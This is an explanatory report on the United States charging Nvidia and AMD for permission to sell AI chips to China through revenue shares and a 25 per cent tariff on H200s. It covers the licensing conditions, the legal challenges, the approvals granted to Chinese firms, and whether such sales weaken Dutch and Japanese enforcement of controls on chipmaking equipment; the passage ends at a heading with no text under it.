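# Paid exceptions to chip export controls and their effect on allied enforcement

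## What are export controls on AI chips, and why do they depend on several countries?

Export controls are laws that bar firms from sending certain goods abroad without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, out of China. It has also pressed allied governments to withhold the machines that Chinese firms could use to make such chips themselves. In 2025 the US government began allowing some chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, while still asking its allies to refuse sales.

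In late 2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would push allies to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American rules or face American restrictions. On 26 November Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the bill, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The US government had meanwhile negotiated a share of the American chip designer Nvidia's sales in China. Five days after Sjoerdsma spoke, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that President Trump had first asked for 50 per cent, that he himself had offered 15, and that they had settled on 25, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

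According to Quell, Sjoerdsma objected to the reach of the bill and the harm to ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machines, which expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China. A Dutch minister would have had reason to object even if the United States had charged no fee. Still, the two events together raise the question of whether a leading state that sells exceptions to its own controls makes its allies less willing to enforce theirs.

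### Licences and the rules for granting them

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer or country. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, handles licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sort the American rules by what obliges a firm to apply:

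- A list-based control follows the item. The Bureau keeps a Commerce Control List, and each entry describes a type of good, often by its performance.
- An end-user control follows the buyer. The Bureau's Entity List names companies and institutions, Huawei among them, that exporters may not supply without a licence.
- An end-use control follows the purpose. An otherwise uncontrolled part needs a licence if it will go into a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For processors, the 2022 definition of "advanced" was 16 nanometres or below.
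- A services control follows the person. American citizens and firms need a licence to help such a factory even when no American goods change hands.

These overlap. When a firm applies to export a listed item, officials also look at who will receive it and what for.

The list entry for AI chips, 3A090, depends on a score called total processing performance. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula as 2 × M × b. M is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, the threshold the Bureau set in 2022.

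The outcome of a license application depends on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to grant the license. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. For most friendly destinations, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies a presumption of approval. The standard also affects how many firms apply, since they are more likely to do so when they do not expect a refusal. When the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, officials forecast about 100 more applications a year.

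For years, Chinese companies could get around the export controls by renting time on chips in foreign data centres (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres serving Chinese firms. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

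### Why AI chips became a target

The official reasons for the controls were mainly military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons, and to track its own citizens. The Bureau also wrote that China's policy of fusing its civilian and military industries made it hard to tell which goods would end up in a weapons programme. If officials cannot tell safe buyers from dangerous ones, there is a case for controlling the chips whoever buys them.

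Chips are also easier to control than the other inputs to AI, such as algorithms, which people can share as files and papers. Advanced chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers and have to be carried across borders.

US goals had also become more ambitious. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now needed "as large a lead as possible". The Bureau cited that policy with approval in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

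The October 2022 rule covered only chips that had both a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second for moving data on and off the chip. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which were close copies of its banned A100 and H100 with slower connections. The October 2023 rule banned the copies too and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had access to H800s, and it trained its R1 model on them. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that under the 2022 thresholds, Nvidia's best 2025 chip would have had 3.54 times the processing performance of the best chip it could export. Under the thresholds in force by 2025, the ratio was 23.6. Permission to sell the H200 brings it back to 3.54, which reverses the Bureau's gains in processing performance since 2022, though the comparison leaves out memory.

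### Where one government is enough, and where it is not

A state can impose export controls alone (unilateral controls) or by agreement with other states (multilateral controls). Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives two reasons for states to prefer multilateral controls. Coordination keeps the buyer from getting the same goods elsewhere, and it keeps the controlling state's exporters from losing business to foreign rivals. When one country's firms replace a sale that another country has forbidden, which is called backfill, the buyer still gets the goods and the controlling state's exporters lose the business.

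The United States and its allies restricted trade with communist states from 1950 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996, and its members share control lists but decide each sale for themselves. The 2022 chip control did not come from either body. The Bureau called it "unilateral" in the rule and committed to replacing it if an international regime adopted an equivalent.

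A state can also use an extraterritorial control, a rule that restricts exports by foreign firms from foreign soil, without their governments' agreement. The American version, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made abroad if they derive from American technology or software, or were made with equipment that does. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. Because the Bureau counts chips made with American machines as American, CSIS concludes that this category includes effectively every chip on earth.

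Nvidia, for example, designs its H200 chip in the United States and has it made in Taiwan, but cannot sell it to a Chinese buyer without an American licence. Washington can block or allow these sales without any ally's consent.

The American government can stop Nvidia without help, but it needs help to stop a Chinese designer from ordering its own chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The extraterritorial rule gives the United States a legal claim over such orders, but enforcement works better if Taiwan wants the same result. Taiwan is the only partner that CSIS credits with even a partial equivalent of the American China-wide control on advanced chips.

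AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory placed next to the processor, and Korean firms are among the leading makers. Memory now limits how fast these chips can work. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the processing performance of Nvidia's leading chips, at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A state that restricts memory can therefore hold back a rival whose processors are adequate. The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but American law covers memory made in Korea only through the extraterritorial rule.

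Chipmaking also depends on machines from several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and Japanese firms supply other essential tools. The United States can withhold American machines and parts, but it ordinarily has no authority over Dutch machines exported from the Netherlands, and its attempts to claim that authority cause disputes. The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). American officials saw the problem from the start. After the 2022 rule, one told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

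In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan partly joined the American controls. The Dutch government used a public-security clause in European Union law to require licences for advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to do the same for 23 types of machine. Their powers are narrower than the American ones. Neither has a real counterpart to the foreign direct product rule, and the European Union has no list of forbidden buyers outside its sanctions. But CSIS warns against blaming the law for every shortfall, since allies can generally control equipment that no international regime covers. Whether they do, and how strictly they enforce the controls, also depends on their resources and on what they want.

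The United States controls AI chip exports more or less alone, and it sells exceptions to that control. It needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation for the separate control on chipmaking equipment, which governs whether China can make its own chips. An H200 licence therefore breaks no promise to either government. If paid exceptions do weaken allied enforcement of the equipment control, they must do so indirectly, by affecting what allied governments conclude about American motives or whether their own sacrifice is worthwhile.

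### What makes an exception a paid one

An exception is permission to make a sale that the control would otherwise forbid. Exceptions are not new and are often routine. For example, the 2022 rule provided for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for equipment going to factories in China with owners from the United States or friendly countries. A paid exception is one that a government grants in return for money paid to it. It differs from an ordinary licence in who decides, what criterion they use, and who gains, though some of these differences are clearer than others.

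On paper, the January 2026 rule still leaves each H200 application to the Bureau "and reviewing agencies", but in practice the president settled the terms with the head of the company. Two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, went further in a letter, objecting to "the President directing you to approve licenses" (Office of Rep. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*). If they are right, officials review the applications after the decision has been made.

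The criterion is more mixed. For an ordinary licence, officials judge the national security merits of a particular sale from incomplete information, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The H200 rule keeps security conditions, requiring an independent laboratory to test the chips and the buyer to screen remote users. The exporter must also certify that shipments to China will not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) justified the change partly on commercial grounds, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, predicted that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The fee was also negotiated. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would pay the same 25 per cent on its more powerful Blackwell chips if the government asked, which suggests that the fee does not rise with the danger of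 the chip.

Ordinary licences and paid exceptions differ most in who gains. With an ordinary licence, the exporter gets its sale and the government gets nothing. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the U.S. Congress provided that "No fee may be charged" for submitting, processing or considering an application. With a paid exception, the exporter still gains. Huang called access to China "a big gift for us" and put the market there at about $100 billion a year. But the government that judges the risk now also earns money when it approves the sale. One lawyer in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) called the legal authority for the earlier 15 per cent deal with Nvidia and its rival AMD "murky".

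The government now collects the 25 per cent H200 fee as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, on their way to a security review and then to China, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Legally, Nvidia pays a customs duty and applies for its licence separately, but the payment still counts as the price of an exception because the White House presented the fee and the permission as a single arrangement.

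## How does the United States charge for permission to sell AI chips to China?

In August 2025 the Trump administration asked Nvidia and AMD for 15 per cent of their revenue from selling weaker chips in China, in exchange for export licences. It charges a 25 per cent customs duty on the stronger H200s bound for China instead, because American law makes it hard to charge an exporter directly.

### From the H20 to the H200

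Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in 2023, but in April 2025 the administration barred the company from shipping it to China anyway. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would get its licences if it paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. AMD accepted the same terms. Trump explained that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something" (quoted in Dong (2026), *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*).

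In August, the administration let Nvidia sell the H20, the same chip it had banned in April. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, concluded that money was the reason for the change. "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue," he said. The timing only partly supports his conclusion, because the administration changed its mind in July, before it announced any fee, but Nvidia got its licences only after it agreed to pay.

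On 8 December 2025 Trump extended the approach to the H200, a much more powerful chip, and wrote on social media that 25 per cent of the sales would be "paid to" the United States. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau issued a rule moving the H200 and AMD's MI325X to case-by-case review. The next day Trump proclaimed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of the same class of chip. The proclamation came hours after a House hearing at which members and expert witnesses were overwhelmingly sceptical of the sales, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Both measures took effect on 15 January.

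### Where the 25 per cent came from

The best evidence on the price is Huang's account to Congress on 1 December 2026. He said it moved from 50 per cent to 15 and then to 25. Huang proposed 15 per cent, the rate Nvidia had already accepted for the H20, and Trump then "decided" on 25. "Of course, we would like it to be lower," Huang added. In the exchange that Cameron reports, neither man tied the figure to what Chinese buyers might do with an H200 or to the cost of reviewing a licence.

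This is one party's account. Huang gave it after White House lawyers had sent his team written guidance urging him to be thoughtful about what he disclosed. He repeatedly said he could not recall other details, and the four lawmakers present said they were dissatisfied. Still, Huang had little reason to falsely claim that the president opened by demanding 50 per cent, because his company needs the president's licences.

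Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and the board reinstated him on the 23rd, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), so some news reports from November call him the former chief executive. He was chief executive when he testified, as CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* confirms. The board said it took input from senior levels of the American government before concluding that his return posed no security risk.

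The government may yet ask for more than a share of sales. In the week of the testimony, Trump told the *New York Post* that he had thought about the government taking an equity stake in Nvidia. A stake would give the government a financial interest in everything Nvidia sells, in China or elsewhere.

### One chip, step by step

The United States can use an import tariff to tax these exports because its licensing rule requires the chips to enter the country first. Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese buyer for $30,000, a price assumed for illustration, and declares the same value to customs.

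1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Left to itself, Nvidia could ship it from there to China, and it would never pass an American customs officer.
2. The licensing rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chip before export, so Nvidia has to bring it to America.
3. At the border Nvidia pays a duty of 25 per cent, or $7,500.
4. The laboratory checks that the chip performs as the licence application claims.
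5. Nvidia exports the chip under its licence and collects $30,000 from the buyer. After the duty it has $22,500, from which it still has to cover its costs.

Nvidia could try to pass the charge on to buyers by raising the price to $37,500, but it is uncertain whether they would accept that. Nvidia acknowledged that it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of the earlier 15 per cent share.

The duty also differs slightly from a share of revenue because it applies to the chip's value when it enters the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia declared $24,000 for a chip that it then sold for $30,000, the government would receive $6,000, or 20 per cent of the revenue.

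The tariff does not mention China. It covers chips within two narrow bands of performance and memory speed, and exempts almost every domestic use, including American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add further exemptions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, write in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that only the H200 and the MI325X fall under both the tariff and the licensing rule. They conclude that the two measures together amount to a 25 per cent export fee.

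Mayer Brown warns that a company also owes the 25 per cent tariff if it brings these chips into the United States and then sells them to a customer in a friendly country. That customer can avoid the tariff by taking delivery directly from Taiwan, but the testing rule prevents a Chinese buyer from doing so.

### Why the money goes through customs

A simple export fee faces two legal obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act bans licence fees, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state.

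The H20 arrangement was vulnerable under the first prohibition, since Trump openly made payment a condition of the licence. With the H200, the government can argue that the licence and the payment are separate, because the Bureau charges nothing for the licence and customs officers collect a duty when the chips are imported. Trump based the duty on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. Egan and Sanders suggest that the testing requirement "might plausibly" be a way around the constitutional bar.

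Dong, a former litigator who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, thinks the arrangement is still illegal. She argues that because an exporter cannot use the licence without paying the duty, the duty is a fee connected with the licence under the Export Control Reform Act, whichever agency collects it.

She also attacks the use of Section 232, and the government's case looks weakest on this point. The government justified the tariff by citing American dependence on foreign chips. Yet the proclamation exempts nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use, and taxes chips that enter the country only because a government rule requires them to. It is hard to see how that reduces dependence on imports.

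The Export Clause argument is less certain. Because the H20 went to China from Taiwan, the government could say that nobody had exported it from an American state, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether the clause reaches such sales. The H200 passes through the United States on its way to China, which gives customs officers something to tax but also brings the sale closer to the constitutional ban on export taxes. Courts have looked past the label on a tax before. In *Thames & Mersey*, the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on insurance for export voyages, reasoning that the insurance was an integral part of exporting.

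In a later case, *Trafigura*, a federal appeals court asked whether a charge rises with the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it relates to a service the government provides. The H200 duty rises with value. Huang's testimony, given ten months after Dong wrote, strengthens her position on the second part of the test, because a rate that two men negotiated is hard to present as the cost of reviewing an application.

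Courts are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. Congress also removed the usual route for challenging the Bureau's decisions, so a plaintiff relying on the export control statute has to show that the Bureau broke a clear and specific prohibition. Plaintiffs in two earlier cases against the Bureau could not identify one. Dong believes that the ban on fees is such a prohibition.

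Nobody had sued when Dong published her analysis on 28 January 2026, and no suit over the chip fee appears to have followed. The parties closest to the transaction have little reason to bring one. Nvidia wants the sales, and its Chinese customers would probably rather pay more than risk losing the chips. Dong thinks that others could show the necessary injury:

- rival chipmakers that sell in China;
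- cloud companies that rent computing to Chinese customers;
- American AI developers that compete with the buyers;
- customers elsewhere whose own orders take longer or cost more;
- states such as California, which collect less corporate tax if the fee lowers Nvidia's profits.

The remedy depends on who sues. A state that complains of lost tax is harmed by the fee, so a court could strike down the fee and leave the licences in place. The United States would then be granting the same exceptions without charge. A rival harmed by the sales would argue that the licences should be struck down too, because Trump's remarks suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without payment.

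### What an exporter has to certify

The payment does not buy a licence automatically. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security, makes case-by-case review depend on certain security requirements. Mayer Brown gives the fullest list of what an applicant must show:

- Performance: the chip is no more powerful than the H200 or MI325X, and a qualified laboratory in the United States will confirm this.
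- Volume: the total processing performance shipped to China and Macau is less than 50 per cent of the total shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Supply: there are enough of the chips in the United States, and the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Users: no prohibited military or other user will receive the chips or reach them over a network. The exporter must submit the buyer's procedures for screening customers, and name remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
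- Services: a buyer that sells AI as a service must make further commitments, for instance that it will not secretly transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Security: the exporter must describe how the recipient will physically protect the chips.

The volume cap is more generous than it sounds because it is based on everything Americans have bought since the H200 came into use in 2024, not just current sales. Egan and Sanders estimate that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85 per cent of them to American customers. The cap is half of that 1.7 million, which would allow China 850,000. It should not grow much, since American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips.

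The supply condition may be impossible to meet honestly. The H200 uses the same TSMC process and packaging as Nvidia's superior Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. The Korean company SK Hynix, which has roughly 60 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had already sold all its 2026 output. An exporter that sends H200s to China would therefore find it hard to prove that no American order suffers. The condition also protects only Americans. Egan and Sanders point out that the rule does not cover capacity diverted from allies, so a Dutch or Japanese company waiting for chips has no claim to priority.

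The Bureau depends heavily on Chinese companies to report who uses the chips. A buyer can pass chips on once they are in China, or rent them out. Egan and Sanders doubt that a company such as Alibaba would screen out customers against the wishes of the Communist Party, especially since Chinese law requires firms to assist the military and security services. They also cite research from late 2024 that Huawei had probably used Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Their think tank favours strict controls, but whatever its politics, American officials have little means of checking what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

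Congress was set to give the Bureau at least $10 million in the 2026 budget to enforce restrictions on who can use advanced chips and for what. At the assumed price, the duty on about 1,330 H200s would raise $10 million.

The conditions also bind the administration less than they bind exporters, because the Bureau wrote them and can change them or approve sales above the cap. In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require 30 days' notice to Congress before the Bureau licenses advanced chips for China. Congress already applies a similar procedure to arms sales.

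### What the Commerce Department has approved

Nearly three months after the White House allowed H200 sales to China, Commerce Department official David Peters told Congress that the department had not approved any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. By May it had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Nvidia had not yet delivered any of the chips. The department gave Congress a list of the applications but kept it confidential.

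Mast made the details public on 19 November 2026, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau had approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered both Nvidia and AMD. Cameron reports that nearly 580,000 were for H200s, about two thirds of the 850,000 that Egan and Sanders expected the cap to allow. If Peters was right, the H200 approvals all date from the later part of the December to May period.

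The documents name several large recipients:

| Company | Main business | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging, games and cloud computing | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Internet search and AI | 43,000 |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 |

These figures come from Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Together the four account for less than a third of the total.

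All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it believes work with the Chinese military. This fits poorly with the rule's promise to keep the chips from military users, though being on the list does not in itself ban exports to a company. The Pentagon added some buyers only after the Bureau had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee also accuses Nvidia of asking to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales.

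EconoTimes (2026), in its report on the released records, notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries depend partly on Beijing, which discouraged purchases in January. Nvidia owes the duty only when a chip enters the United States, so Washington has collected nothing on chips that have not shipped, though it has already taken the political damage of approving the sales. At the assumed $30,000 each, 580,000 H200s would bring in about $4.35 billion if Nvidia shipped them all.

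### A tighter rule on rented chips

The same week Mast released the records, the administration moved to close the loophole that let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, but officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to firms headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

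"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. The tariff's performance band puts an H200 between 14,000 and 17,500, so the threshold equals roughly 690 to 860 of them. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among them. It also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a risk that chips will be diverted to buyers who could not get a licence. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt in those countries, though suppliers must report the shipments.

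The security case for the rule is clear, because a Chinese company renting abroad could use Blackwell chips, which the administration has not licensed for sale in China, and the Bureau had no say over who used them. But the rule also makes a licensed H200 more attractive to a Chinese firm that can no longer rent computing in Malaysia, where it paid no duty to the United States. Renting and buying are close enough substitutes that Dong had named cloud companies among those who could sue over the H200 licences, since they stood to lose Chinese customers. Neither the Bureau's announcement nor Morrison Foerster's analysis suggests that officials wanted to steer buyers towards paid exceptions.

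The two policies are hard for foreign data-centre operators to reconcile. A Malaysian company now needs an American licence before it can install the equivalent of about 900 H200s to rent to Tencent, while American companies hold approvals to sell Tencent 150,000 chips.

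## Why would paid exceptions weaken the cooperation of allies?

Licensing H200 sales breaks no promise to the Netherlands or Japan, so anyone who expects the sales to weaken allied enforcement has to explain why an allied government would care. There are four plausible reasons, and an ally could act on any one of them alone.

### Less denial, a doubtful motive and a harder argument at home

The simplest reason is that the ally gets less for its sacrifice. The Netherlands gives up sales of chipmaking machines, which leaves China with less advanced computing. If the United States then sells China advanced chips, the same sacrifice has a smaller effect. How much smaller depends partly on volume, since a few thousand H200s would hardly matter and several hundred thousand might. It also depends on what the ally wants. A chip goes out of date in a few years, while a lithography machine can produce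 new chips for much longer. A government that mainly fears a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry could disregard the H200 sales and keep refusing to export the machines.

The sales may also change what allies believe about American motives. Michael Mastanduno, a Dartmouth political scientist and historian of CoCom, described such a reaction in a Texas National Security Review podcast, *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025). He said Washington told its allies what to restrict, then offered China looser controls on software and AI in return for critical minerals and soybean purchases. The allies objected to the "side deal", he said, especially if they suspected "mercantilist reasons". Mastanduno was paraphrasing the allies and named no government, and the deal he described involved trade concessions, not payments to the US Treasury.

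A fee makes it easier for allies to suspect that the United States grants exceptions for commercial gain. In the 1980s many people abroad thought it used CoCom exceptions to reach markets first, though the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* investigated this and found no evidence for it. Today allies know that Washington earns money from the H200, because the president announced the percentage. That doesn't prove that the security case was a pretext, since a government can honestly judge a chip safe enough to sell and still charge for permission, much as it charges for drilling rights. But allies cannot easily tell whether the fee influenced the judgement.

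Paid exceptions also give allied firms an argument for being allowed to sell to China. ASML can ask its minister why Dutch shareholders should forgo Chinese revenue when Nvidia's need not. That makes refusal politically harder, even for a minister who thinks the control worthwhile. Competitors' sales have influenced firms before. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Toshiba's machine-tool company had turned down Soviet buyers but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. France was a fellow member of the export control regime, not its leader, so the case doesn't show whether a sale by the leader would have more influence.

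### A leader that stops paying

A leader that sells exceptions also gives up a way to prove it is serious. The political scientist Lisa Martin (1992) argued that states often join sanctions because another state pushes them to through persuasion, threats and promises. This works only if the others believe the leader will follow through. She concluded that the leader's credibility comes mainly from the involvement of international institutions and from its willingness to bear heavy costs itself.

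Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, explained how the costs a leading state accepts help it win allies' cooperation on sanctions. Every state would like others to carry the burden of a sanction while it goes on trading, so the leading state has to link the sanction to a threat or a side payment. Allies will discount both if they think it may drop the policy next year. A leading state that has publicly adopted an expensive measure would lose face by dropping it, which Martin calls an audience cost. Allies can see this, so they take the threat or promise more seriously.

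In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Martin examined 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. She also tested her argument on four episodes: the American-led embargo on the Soviet gas pipeline, high-technology sanctions against the Soviet Union, American sanctions on Latin American governments over human rights, and British sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War. The high-technology case is the closest of the four to chip controls.

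When the United States refused to let Nvidia sell the H200, it was visibly giving up a large market that its own industry could have served. Now it collects a quarter of the value of each chip sold. It still gives up some sales by withholding the Blackwell line, but no institution like CoCom exists for chips to make up for the smaller sacrifice, and American officials bargain with each government separately. If Martin is right, the leader's own sacrifice should matter more now than it did in the Cold War.

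Her statistics are suggestive at best. A frightening crisis could lead a state to adopt costly sanctions and also lead its friends to join, without either causing the other. Her measure of cost describes the leader's strategy and is only a proxy for audience costs. Her estimates are also imprecise. In every scenario, the margin of error for the predicted number of cooperating countries extended down to one. The data include only sanctions that a state imposed.

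Mastanduno argues that the example Washington sets affects how well its allies cooperate. In *Economic Containment* (1992), he examines how CoCom's members achieved effective cooperation from 1949 to 1990. He connects the embargo's decline during the détente of the 1970s with export competition and the use of controls as a bargaining tool, and he considers American leadership central to the effort to strengthen the embargo in the 1980s. In a later article, he and Jennifer Lind make the point about example most plainly, writing that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too.

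Martin's and Mastanduno's theories can lead to different conclusions. In Martin's theory, the cost a leader bears affects what allies expect it to do next, while Mastanduno's concerns how the leader's conduct affects what other members treat as normal. Suppose Washington sold H200s but gave all the proceeds to allied firms that had lost Chinese business. Under Martin's theory, this should reassure allies because Washington would again be bearing a cost. Under Mastanduno's, the sales would still show allies that members are allowed to sell.

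### A model of one ally's choice

A small model helps to show when these effects would matter. Suppose an ally compares what it gains by complying with what it loses. It complies if

qB + P ≥ S

- B is the value to the ally of full denial, meaning a China that gets none of the controlled technology.
- q is the share of that denial still in force, from 0 to 1.
- P is the penalty the ally would suffer for defecting.
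- S is the value of the sales it gives up by complying.

Let B = 10, S = 4 and P = 0. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. If the leader sells a little and q is 0.8, compliance is worth 8, which is more than 4, so the ally complies. If the leader sells a lot and q falls to 0.3, compliance is worth only 3, so the ally defects unless the leader threatens a penalty of at least 1. With no penalty, the ally defects when q falls below S ÷ B, or 0.4.

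The leader can therefore sell exceptions until q falls to 0.4 without losing this ally, and each sale looks harmless until one pushes q below that level. The ally may defect sooner if it expects q to fall. If q is 0.8 today and the ally thinks it may soon drop to 0.3, its expected q falls below 0.4 only when it puts the chance of that drop above 80 per cent. An ally with S = 7 would defect as soon as it put the chance above 20 per cent.

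Each of the four reasons affects at least one of these terms. Sales to China lower q directly. A revenue motive may lower the ally's estimate of B, since the ally may assume that Washington would not sell something truly dangerous. Complaints from allied firms give S more political weight. If the leader bears no cost, its allies have reason to expect a lower q later, and perhaps to doubt that it would ever impose P.

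The model attributes all denial to the ally's compliance. This is reasonable for the Netherlands, because ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines and a Dutch refusal is enough to deny them. It is less reasonable for a country whose firms have rivals. If such a country's defection would lower q only from 0.8 to 0.7, its compliance protects a tenth of B, which is worth 1, against lost sales of 4. That country has reason to defect even if the United States never sells an exception, and only a penalty of 3 or more would keep it in compliance.

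The value of B is also open to question. Drezner (2000) noted that no statistical test had found a significant positive link between international cooperation and the success of sanctions, and that at least four studies had found the least cooperation in the successful cases. Those studies measured whether pressure succeeded, which often meant whether the target changed its policy. Withholding a machine that only one company makes is a different task, and it is hard to do without the supplier's cooperation.

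### American chips and Dutch machines

Paid exceptions could also hurt allies more directly, by reducing their sales of chipmaking equipment. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's Ascend 910b AI chip on deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which Dutch and Japanese companies export. These machines are a generation behind ASML's most advanced systems, and SMIC imported more of them when it could not get the newer kind. If Alibaba buys H200s instead of Huawei's chips, SMIC needs less capacity and may order fewer machines. The United States collects a duty on each H200, none of which goes to the Dutch government.

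Allied toolmakers would lose machine sales if the American chips replaced Chinese ones rather than adding to them. SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, is far below TSMC's. If SMIC can already sell every working chip it makes, H200s fill unmet demand and SMIC keeps buying machines. Replacement becomes more likely as Chinese output grows. The lost sales are inferred from how the industry works, and no figure for them exists.

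Even if the loss is real, it does not obviously push allies to defect. ASML would lose these sales whether or not the Netherlands enforced its controls, so they do not belong in S, which counts only what the ally gives up by complying. If anything, weaker Chinese demand for machines makes defection less profitable. The loss still matters as a grievance, because a Dutch minister who suspects that the United States is taking over a market it told the Netherlands to leave will find it harder to defend the next request from Washington.

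### Why allies might go on complying

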